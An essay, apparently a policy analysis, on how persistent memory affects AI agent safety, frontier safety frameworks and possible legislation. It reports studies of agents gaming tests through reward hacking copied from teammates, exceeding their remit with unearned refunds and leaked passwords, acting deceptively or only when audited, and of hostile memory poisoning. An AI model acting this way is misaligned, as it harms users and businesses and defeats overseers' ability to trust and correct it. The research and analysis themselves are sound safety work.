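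Let f(M) be the chance that a system with memory set M responds unsafely to a request. A test on a fresh account estimates f(∅), where ∅ means an empty memory. The risk in real use is

R = the average of f(M) over the memories that real systems hold

R equals f(∅) only if memory makes no difference on average. Even then, f(M) could be very high for a few users, and a test on a fresh account would miss them.

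### Users' notes and agents' lessons

Testers typically examine a model by itself or, if it is an agent, with its tools. Bogen argues that in a personalised assistant, risk comes from the combination of the model and the personal data it has accumulated about the user. The sycophancy experiments partly support her, because several models gave worse answers to the same question once they had notes about the user. But those experiments don't measure how far standard safety tests understate the risk, and Bogen doesn't estimate it.

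Outside researchers would have trouble studying the effects of memory because they rarely get access to real users' data. Bogen recalls that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying personalised advertising and misinformation. Facebook claimed they had violated users' privacy, which the researchers and regulators disputed. Conversations with an assistant are usually far more private than the advertisements someone sees, so an AI company could more easily use privacy as an excuse for refusing access, though the concern would often be more justified too.

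In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) worries that learning on the job could change an agent's alignment, or how well its aims match what people want from it. Suppose a developer trains an agent to be honest with people, and the agent later concludes that some animals or other AIs count as people and saves that conclusion. It would then extend its honesty to them, even though its training hasn't changed. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

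The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies will give agents memory, because a worker who can't learn on the job is of limited use.
2. Agents will save conclusions and habits as well as plain facts.
3. Some of these will change what an agent in effect pursues.
4. Developers will find it hard to block such changes without also blocking useful learning.

Companies have already started giving agents memory. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, but Claude can now keep its own files. Experiments also show that agents act on lessons they have saved. The claim about what agents pursue is still mostly conjecture. Herd's evidence for it was anecdotal, such as reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and Herd called these signals noisy. Herd also accepted that an agent's values might become more coherent as it reflects on them,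 which could be good or bad. Researchers could already test the idea with simple agents, as Herd pointed out, and several groups have since run related experiments.

### What harmless work did to refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had the same weights both times, and none of the software problems had involved harmful code.

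One possible explanation is that any long addition to the prompt distracts a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, saved what they had learned, and then faced harmful tasks. As a control, the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks the agents carried out.

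| Model | No experience | Experience from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so the problem lies in what the agents had saved. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models a fixed store of harmless experience and tried them on three safety tests. The harmful share went up in all 21 comparisons, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. A single 2-point increase could easily be chance, but increases in all 21 comparisons are hard to explain that way.

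Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that harmless experience consists almost entirely of examples of getting things done. A note on how to fill in an online form lists the steps but doesn't mention when to refuse. The more such notes the agent retrieved, the less safely it behaved. DeChant (2025) had predicted something similar in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*. Researchers already knew that enough examples in a prompt can override a model's safeguards, and DeChant suggested that recalled events could accidentally do the same.

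The obvious remedies helped only partly. When agents also faced harmful tasks and saved their refusals to memory, they became safer but began refusing harmless requests. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### A refund that changed an agent's behaviour

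The coding agent became more willing to obey bad requests, but in a second set of experiments, Shao and colleagues found agents that did harm without being asked. The researchers wrote 40 work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. They then gave seven models a new request for which the shortcut was a bad idea. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business 71.8% of the time on average when they had the history, and never when they didn't. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

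The researchers wrote these histories to make the shortcut tempting, so 71.8% measures how easily a bad lesson can mislead a model, not how often agents learn one. They also let a customer service agent build its own history over 100 simulated rounds, and tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

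Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Herd's claim about what agents pursue, because the agent was supposed to help customers on the business's behalf but had in effect started to pursue ratings. However, the experiment covered only one simulated job with ten test requests, and giving away refunds is a much smaller change than revising a view of who counts as a person. The timing is worrying for testers because the agent would have passed a safety test before release and another at round 50.

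### Testing the same agent as its memory grows

If an assistant makes more mistakes in its twelfth month than in its first, memory may be to blame, or the work may have become harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran into this problem when they gave an agent 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company that was approaching collapse. Privacy breaches and other violations accumulated, but they also did so for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

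To isolate memory, the researchers used this procedure:

1. Let the agent process a number of ordinary items, ℓ, and save what it normally would.
2. Freeze a copy of its memory.
3. Give it a fixed set of harmless requests, without letting it save anything new.
4. Give the same requests to the same model with no memory.
5. Blame memory for a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.
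6. Repeat with a larger ℓ.

The result is q(ℓ), the share of requests on which memory caused a violation after ℓ items. If q(ℓ) rises while the requests stay the same, the increase can't be due to harder requests.

The failure rate usually rose as the agent processed more information. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, memory designs that searched widely and kept information for a long time reached failure rates of about 30% to 50%. A design that mostly used recent information stayed at roughly 10% to 20%, however much the agent had processed. These rates come from a stress test that used only requests on which at least one design had already failed. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose.

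Some of the failures would have been hard to foresee from any single memory. In one, an assistant had handled an email about a £15,000 severance payment and another about a £25,000 payment. Its software summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which neither email mentioned. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how such errors can grow when software summarises repeatedly, losing detail each time. For example, a user's mild preference for trains could end up recorded as a refusal to fly.

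Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that can open files and run programs on a user's computer. They planted fake passwords, gave the agents 20 routine programming tasks, and varied the amount of unrelated, harmless work in memory. The agents exposed the passwords more often when memory held more of this work, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. No agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 10% on one platform but reached 30% on the other. With 20 tasks, the difference is only two failures versus six, but it supports Bogen's point that testing a model separately from the software around it can give misleading results.

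Notes about a user's personality can also affect an agent's actions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 105 work scenarios in which a remembered trait, such as impatience or care with money, was irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent that remembers its user as thrifty might choose the cheapest backup plan for a company's payroll records. All eight models picked worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios, so these rates, like those in PersistBench, don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

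These experiments make the problem look serious, but they also show that a system can be tested with its memory in place. A developer could let an agent work for a simulated year, save copies of its memory at intervals and test the agent with each copy. This would cost more than testing a fresh model and could never cover everything that millions of users might tell an assistant, but it would catch the kind of steady decline that these researchers found.

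A developer could also check memories when they are used. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that uses the request and the retrieved memories to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% in the university office. Its other scores imply that very roughly half of its alarms were false. If the software responds to an alarm by ignoring the memories, a false alarm often does little harm, but it could be dangerous if one of those memories recorded a peanut allergy.

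### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

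Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated.

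These figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A rule that treated every agent with a shared record as equally risky would ignore this large difference in susceptibility between models.

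Vaid tested what agents see of one another's work, not what an assistant remembers about a user. The shared record does count as cross-session state, because it carried code from one round to the next. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. But the experiment that most resembles an agent's private memory, in which a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, found little effect. The figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

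The habit therefore persisted in a continuing conversation but mostly disappeared when the agent wrote notes for its successor. This is somewhat reassuring about short notes, but it is a reason to worry about sessions that never end. Vaid leaves open what would happen if an accepted cheat stayed in a memory store that many agents consult for months.

Vaid recommends that developers test models with access to other agents' graded work, since testing one agent alone would have missed most of the cheating. When Vaid added a note that an audit had later overturned the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied it, which suggests that keeping a bad example out of a shared record is better than labeling it afterwards.

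### False and hostile entries

An outsider can also put false information into a memory store. In a stateless system, a hostile instruction stops working when the session ends. A system with memory can save the instruction, which can then affect every later session that retrieves it. Suppose the system retrieves a false entry in 5% of sessions, and the user has 400 sessions before anyone deletes the entry. It would affect about 20 of them, and the user might not notice anything wrong in any of those sessions.

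Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember for marketing purposes. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and many wanted assistants to remember them as trusted sources.

These figures count attempts, so they don't show for how many people a company has successfully altered an assistant's memory. Microsoft reports that the attempts varied in effectiveness between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the earlier problems in its own assistant. Microsoft sells security software, which gives it a reason to publicise such threats, though 50 examples in two months is a modest claim.

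In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance on AI agents with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. They warn that each component of an agent, including its memory, gives attackers another way in. They advise organisations to monitor how agents use memory, to keep evaluating agents throughout development and use, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. However, the agencies list memory alongside tools and outside data sources, so their guidance supports stricter security for agents in general but gives no particular reason to regulate agents for having memory.

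Before release, a developer can test whether an assistant accepts suspicious memory entries, but these tests can't cover entries that outsiders invent later. Catching those requires someone to inspect the memory while the system is in use, which is easier if the memory is readable.

### How memory can help overseers

Overseers can use a memory store as a record of what a system has done and learned. DeChant takes both this benefit and the risk of deception seriously. An agent that remembers what it has told people can keep up a more complicated lie. It might also learn when safety audits tend to happen and behave well during them. The evidence for these risks is thin. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning, but a scratchpad is a crude substitute for months of memory.

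On the other hand, nobody can watch everything an agent does when it works for days at a time, so people have to rely on records. They also need to know what an agent did before they can explain why. Shao and colleagues, for example, could use records to trace the customer service agent's sudden change to one refund, which would have been much harder if its only record had been a set of adjusted weights.

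DeChant adds that developers who control an agent's memory can withhold information about past audits, making it harder for the agent to predict the next one. Developers can't easily keep general knowledge from an agent with internet access, but the agent's own history isn't on the internet.

DeChant proposes four principles for getting these benefits safely. Current products follow some of them better than others.

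| Principle | Reason for it | Current products |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the memories | They can see what may affect the agent | Saved facts are readable; profiles stored as numbers aren't |
| Users can add and delete memories | They can protect their privacy and remove bad examples | Most assistants allow it, though deletion may take several steps |
| Memory can be detached from the rest of the system | Deletion can be complete | Text stores can be detached; information learned through retraining can't |
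| Agents can't edit their memories | An agent can't falsify its own record | ChatGPT and Claude both update memories automatically |

Storing memory separately from the model also helps testers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues could compare an agent with and without its memories only because they could remove the memories without changing the model. A strict rule on memory stores would make this comparison much harder if companies responded by training a separate model on each user's history.

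The ban on editing is the least practical of the principles. If a boy outgrows his peanut allergy, the assistant should update its note. DeChant also acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and keeping them accurate. Someone who used an agent to commit fraud could delete the evidence and cite privacy as the reason.

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the agent's working memory, which it can update, separate from a log of what it did and which memories it used. Spain's data protection regulator already distinguishes these two kinds of record, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. The EU AI Act will require automatic logging, but only for high-risk systems.

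### Warning signs spread over many sessions

Some dangers are visible only across sessions. A person might mention sleeping badly one evening, quitting a job the next week and giving away a pet the week after. Each remark is ordinary, but a friend who heard all three would worry. Someone could also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless and ask for each one in a new session. A stateless system would evaluate each request separately and might approve them all.

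Developers have begun to describe this kind of detection, at least for distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces safety updates that help ChatGPT identify subtle or changing cues that risk is emerging over time. This is a company's description of its own product, but it shows that OpenAI doesn't consider a user's latest message enough to judge risk. The argument is plausible for misuse split across sessions, but less evidence supports it.

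Giving the chatbot more history may not be the best way to catch these patterns, because a long history can contain the warning signs and also make the chatbot worse at responding to them. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. This problem arises within a single session, without persistent memory.

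A separate monitor could read the history instead. It could alert a human reviewer, or tell the chatbot to offer crisis support, without passing on everything the user had disclosed. OpenAI already reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare cases when memory is off. A company can therefore keep some state for oversight without offering a chatbot that remembers personal details. Memory without oversight would be worse. A companion chatbot could use what it remembers about a break-up to keep someone talking, while nobody checked whether that person was in danger.

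### Records that overseers need and users want deleted

The records that help overseers are often the ones users most want to delete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. That makes sense if an agent, or an attacker who controls it, might be trying to hide its actions. But data protection law gives people a right to erasure, and a user who asks an assistant to forget a miscarriage shouldn't need a security team's approval.

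Suppose an assistant used its memory of a user's break-up to sell them a more expensive subscription. The user deletes the memory in March, and a regulator opens an investigation in May. If the company deleted every copy, the best evidence is gone. If it kept a copy in its logs, it can help the regulator, but it still holds a painful disclosure that the user asked it to remove. A dishonest company could use its privacy duties as an excuse to destroy evidence, or its safety duties as an excuse to keep data.

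Keeping everything is a poor approach even for oversight. The agencies warn that agents can produce enormous logs, often so repetitive and loosely structured that the useful parts are hard to find.

For many agents, keeping records for oversight conflicts less with privacy than it seems to. To understand why the customer service agent went wrong, the researchers needed to know that a high rating followed an unreasonable refund, but they didn't need the customer's name. Logs for an agent that repairs software may need hardly any personal data. Companies could keep such records for a long time with little loss of privacy.

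Distress is harder because a company can't remove what someone revealed about their mental health and still use it to notice that they are getting worse. It can restrict who sees the record and delete it early, but a decline that takes three months to become obvious won't show up in records kept for 30 days.

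## Memory in the safety frameworks of frontier developers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California's and New York's laws on frontier models require large developers to have them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, note that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. If a framework leaves out a risk, a law that relies on it may miss that risk too.

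OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not set a threshold for memory. That makes sense if memory matters only because it makes a model more capable, since capability tests should detect the difference, but less sense if memory can cause harm gradually through ordinary conversations, without the model gaining a dangerous ability.

### How a framework works

A framework normally has four parts:

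1. The developer names a capability that worries it, such as breaking into computer systems.
2. It sets a threshold, which describes how much of that capability would be dangerous.
3. It tests each new model against the threshold.
4. If a model meets the threshold, certain safeguards must be in place before the developer goes further.

In symbols, the safeguards are required if

c(m, e) ≥ T

where c is the capability that testers find in model m under test conditions e, and T is the threshold. The conditions include the tools the model can use and how long it has to work. They could also include a memory store.

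OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this process. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might meet the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing.

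OpenAI set the Critical threshold well before it knew how to respond to a model that met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticized the company for not yet specifying its response. A threshold for memory could have the same problem, because naming a concern is much easier than deciding what to do about it.

### What the three developers track

OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU requirements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current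 on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

| Framework | Capabilities or uses with thresholds | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Removed from the tracked categories in 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Named as a risk, but without thresholds |
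| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | A threshold for misuse |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, automated research | No threshold for manipulating users |

In these frameworks, "self-improvement" mostly means an AI speeding up AI research. An assistant that learns after release to keep its answers short is not improving itself in that sense.

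Memory can still help a system reach some of these thresholds. The top tier for loss of control in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for "extended, sustained periods of time". An agent that lost its memory every day would struggle to do that. But a very long session might work just as well as memory, so the threshold sensibly specifies the ability, not how the agent gets it.

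Anthropic goes further, because its table lists "capability or usage" thresholds. The threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how much people rely on an AI and how much access it has to sensitive assets. The AI must also be able to pursue goals by itself and be deceptive enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Two agents built on the same model could therefore fall on different sides of this threshold. An agent with a year of a company's confidential files in its memory seems closer to the threshold than an agent that starts each day with none. Anthropic expects that, for now, the threshold will apply mainly to systems used inside AI companies.

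The timing of Anthropic's reviews is less suited to memory. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it must publish a further analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or starts internal use of a model that poses significantly greater risks. Giving an existing model a larger memory wouldn't ordinarily count as either. The next scheduled report would cover that model, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to test it with a full memory store.

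A new threshold in this policy would also bind Anthropic less than it once would have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that a careful company that stops could leave development to careless ones.

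### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

OpenAI's original framework included persuasion as a category, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's reasons concern its criteria for tracked risks, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* says should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its terms of use, limits on political campaigning and monitoring after release. Experts disagreed about the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others, including a former OpenAI employee, voicing concerns.

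The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable matters most for memory. If an assistant slowly makes someone more cautious with money over two years, the harm isn't instantaneous, and the person might recover from it. The harm is also far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe. Under these criteria, most of the harms people fear from memory would not qualify even if researchers proved them.

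OpenAI now again covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which has to meet the EU's Code of Practice, where harmful manipulation is a compulsory subject. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no tiers for manipulation. It still argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, are best handled by monitoring after release.

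Google DeepMind chose to test for the risk in advance. Google DeepMind (2025) defines it as the misuse of a model's manipulative abilities to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", likely causing severe harm. That wording can include gradual influence. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

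Google DeepMind (2026) describes these tests, in which researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a source without AI or to an AI with or without explicit instructions to steer them, and measure their attitudes and behaviour afterwards. The tests cover both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. This before-and-after comparison works well for identifying a manipulative model but is poorly suited to measuring the effects of a year of memory. Google DeepMind is also able to study memory, as it did in the five-day trial of AI with and without it.

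The threshold is still exploratory, and version 3.1 places it under misuse. That category covers someone who uses Gemini to manipulate voters, but it poorly fits an assistant that manipulates its own user because its developer trained it to please. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

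Google has the better approach to persuasion in general. In the experiments on political persuasion, training and instructions mattered more than personal details, and a developer can test both before release. OpenAI's preference for monitoring is more convincing for memory, because an assistant's memory of a user is mostly empty on the first day. However, a team that looks for coordinated propaganda won't notice one assistant telling one anxious user to avoid index funds.

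### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. The Safety and Security chapter requires providers to assess four risks in every case, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

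The drafters came closer to addressing memory in their definition of harmful manipulation than any of the three developers did. The definition includes personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. An assistant that used its notes on a user's fears to choose its arguments would fit much of this description. But the risk must also involve large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and it must amount to a strategic distortion of what they believe or do. An assistant that gave ten million people slightly flattering advice would meet the first of these conditions but not the second, because the distortion wouldn't be strategic.

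Providers must also consider where risks come from. The Code divides these sources into capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something the model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its surroundings allow it to do. The lists don't name memory, but several entries could cover it:

- Learning new tasks adaptively and planning over long periods are both capabilities.
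- Access to tools is an affordance, and an agent's memory is usually a tool.
- The vulnerability of particular groups and interactions with other AI systems are also on the list, which could bring in lonely users and shared memory stores.

Memory is best classed as an affordance, because the software around the model supplies it. Under the Code, providers should also update their report on a model when its affordances or its integration into products change materially. A provider that gave a released model access to years of conversations would struggle to argue that the change was immaterial. The Code is therefore better suited to memory than Anthropic's policy, which requires an extra review only for a more capable or riskier model.

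Loss of control is the other named risk that memory could contribute to. The Code covers this without treating every system that saves notes as dangerous. Its weakness is that providers decide for themselves which sources are relevant to each risk, so a company could comply without testing a model with a realistic memory store.

### Memory as a condition of testing

The case for leaving the thresholds unchanged is that memory isn't dangerous by itself. Remembering a user's nut allergy, for example, doesn't make a recipe app better at hacking. If memory does make a model more dangerous, a good test should show this, provided the testers switch memory on.

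Developers already treat tools this way. Astra met the Critical threshold on the assumption that it had the right tools and access, and the top cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI also treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better software around it may reveal more. Adding memory to the test conditions would follow the same logic. In the notation above, testers would look for the highest c(m, e) across realistic conditions e, including those with memory.

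Some evidence suggests that giving models memory during safety tests would change the results. When Anthropic introduced its memory tool in 2025, it reported that an agent did 39% better on an internal search test when it had the tool and its software cleared old material from the context window. Clearing alone improved performance by 29%, so memory added only a modest amount. The test also measured ordinary searching, not a dangerous capability. Still, a model just below a threshold could pass a safety test without memory but fail if given it.

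Developers usually report test results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. A score is hard to interpret unless the card states whether the model had memory during the test and what that memory contained. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to describe tests of each model's capabilities and behaviour, but doesn't require these details about memory.

Developers can also withhold memory from a product. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and act for the user, with memory switched off because a malicious web page might trick the agent into revealing what ChatGPT remembered. OpenAI also treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered separate safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. The decision about memory was an ordinary security precaution and didn't depend on any threshold. It is an encouraging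 precedent because it shows that a company can withhold memory from a risky product without a special category for it, though the precedent is fragile because nothing in the framework obliges OpenAI to do the same next time.

### Harm that no single test would find

Testing with memory on won't help if the harm never takes the form of a dangerous capability. Suppose an assistant does a small amount of harm in each session, by agreeing a little too readily or by making a friend's company seem like more trouble than it is worth. The total after n sessions is

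H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

where each h is the harm from one session. A test of one session measures a single h, which may be too small to detect. Even a test with a full memory store only measures one session late in the series. It can show that the assistant has become more sycophantic, but it can't show what two years of sycophancy did to the user.

A capability threshold, however low, can miss this kind of harm because flattering someone takes very little ability. A weak model with a long memory might flatter people more than a strong one.

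But this doesn't show that frameworks should include a threshold for memory. In the trials so far, an AI's warmth affected people more than its memory did, and no framework has a threshold for warmth either. Developers could also reply that they never meant the frameworks to cover every risk. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and deals with others through its usage policy and its research on social impacts.

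That reply is fair if somebody examines the slower harms as carefully. But the frameworks have thresholds, scheduled reports and sometimes outside reviewers. A usage policy mainly governs what customers do with a product, so it does little to restrain a company that makes its own assistant too agreeable. Developers are right to treat memory as a test condition for catastrophic risks, and they should do so consistently. The frameworks leave a real gap on the slower harms, but extending them to cover those harms would mix two very different problems.

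### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive also focused on capability when proposing new laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the whole industry.

None of the five principles described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) depends on memory. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or used one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for risks in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The speed limit might be a waiting period before a model "with significantly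 greater capabilities" could help to build the next one. A company that gave an old model a much larger memory would probably not trigger any of these duties.

The proposed embedded evaluators could help with memory. Because they would have roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices and risk controls, they could check more easily than outside researchers whether anyone is studying how assistants behave with real users' memories. Amodei doesn't propose this use, and users might not want more people near their conversations.

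Amodei would leave other bodies free to deal with slower harms. He thinks any federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, likewise leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states. This would preserve laws such as New York's limit on the information about children that chatbots can use, as well as lawsuits that describe memory as a design defect.

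Supporters of strict rules for frontier models disagree about what states should be allowed to regulate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei on liability and opposes federal limits on state safety rules for frontier models, but is open to federal limits on state rules for more ordinary questions, including child safety. Most existing rules on memory address those more ordinary questions. If Congress accepted that division and passed weak rules of its own, a bill that tightened control of the most capable models could also remove the strictest American limits on memory.

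## How a rule based on memory could be written

Developers' frameworks set no threshold for memory, so a legislature that wanted stricter rules for systems with memory would have to draft its own. It could start from the plain definition of memory as information saved from one session for use in a later one. This definition describes ChatGPT's saved facts well but works less well as a legal test, because some companies would design around it and a lot of ordinary software fits it.

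### What would count as memory

The plain definition depends on when a session ends, which the developer decides. In *Memanto* (2026), a memory system for agents, a session lasts six hours by default, and agents can recall information from earlier sessions. Project Liberty, which campaigns for people's control over their data, estimates that a token is about three-quarters of a word, so a context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. Someone who exchanged 2,000 words with a companion app every evening would take just over a year to fill it, and a developer could count that whole period as one session.

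A rule could count hours instead of sessions, as New York's twelve-hour rule does, but it would then also cover a simple chatbot whose user came back the next morning to finish an essay.

Users can also store the information themselves, for example by keeping a page of personal details on a laptop and pasting it into each new chat. The provider saves nothing, and few people would want to regulate this. But a company could use the same method to get around the law, by offering a profile to download at the end of each conversation and asking the user to upload it at the start of the next.

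*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, offers a stricter test. A system qualifies if it keeps its identity between sessions, maintains durable state that it owns and can change, and can use that state in later actions. The test excludes a history supplied for a single answer and a tool that only reads from a fixed library. The downloaded profile is a borderline case because the software writes it but the user holds the file.

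Coding agents are harder to classify because they work in folders full of saved files. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype that records every tool it uses but loses the record when the program stops. Saving that record to disk would give Ark persistent memory. *Memorix* (2026) counts what an agent leaves behind as part of its memory, including patches and intermediate results, which agents often read again in later sessions. If a law used that definition, an agent could enter a stricter class just by saving the work someone asked it to do.

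*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of 13 coding agents, defines memory more narrowly. Instructions written by the user don't count, because the agent never changes them. Cline and Gemini CLI do have memory, because they write notes for themselves in project files. This definition is still hard to apply. The paper counts Aider among the agents with memory, although Aider keeps only a user-written settings file and a cache that speeds up its work. It counts OpenHands as having none, although OpenHands loads similar user-written files. A company could exploit this uncertainty by having its agent draft each note and ask the user to click "save", which would make the user the nominal author.

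Memory can also sit outside the provider's control. In an example from *Everything is Context* (2025), a developer gives an agent memory by naming a file on the local machine, so a rule limited to information on the provider's servers would not cover it. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes running memory as a separate service that any compatible agent can use. One company could then sell an agent that saves nothing while another sells the storage. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that companies may split up or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid regulatory thresholds without making them much safer. A law could put the duties on whoever sells the two parts together, but some users will connect the parts themselves.

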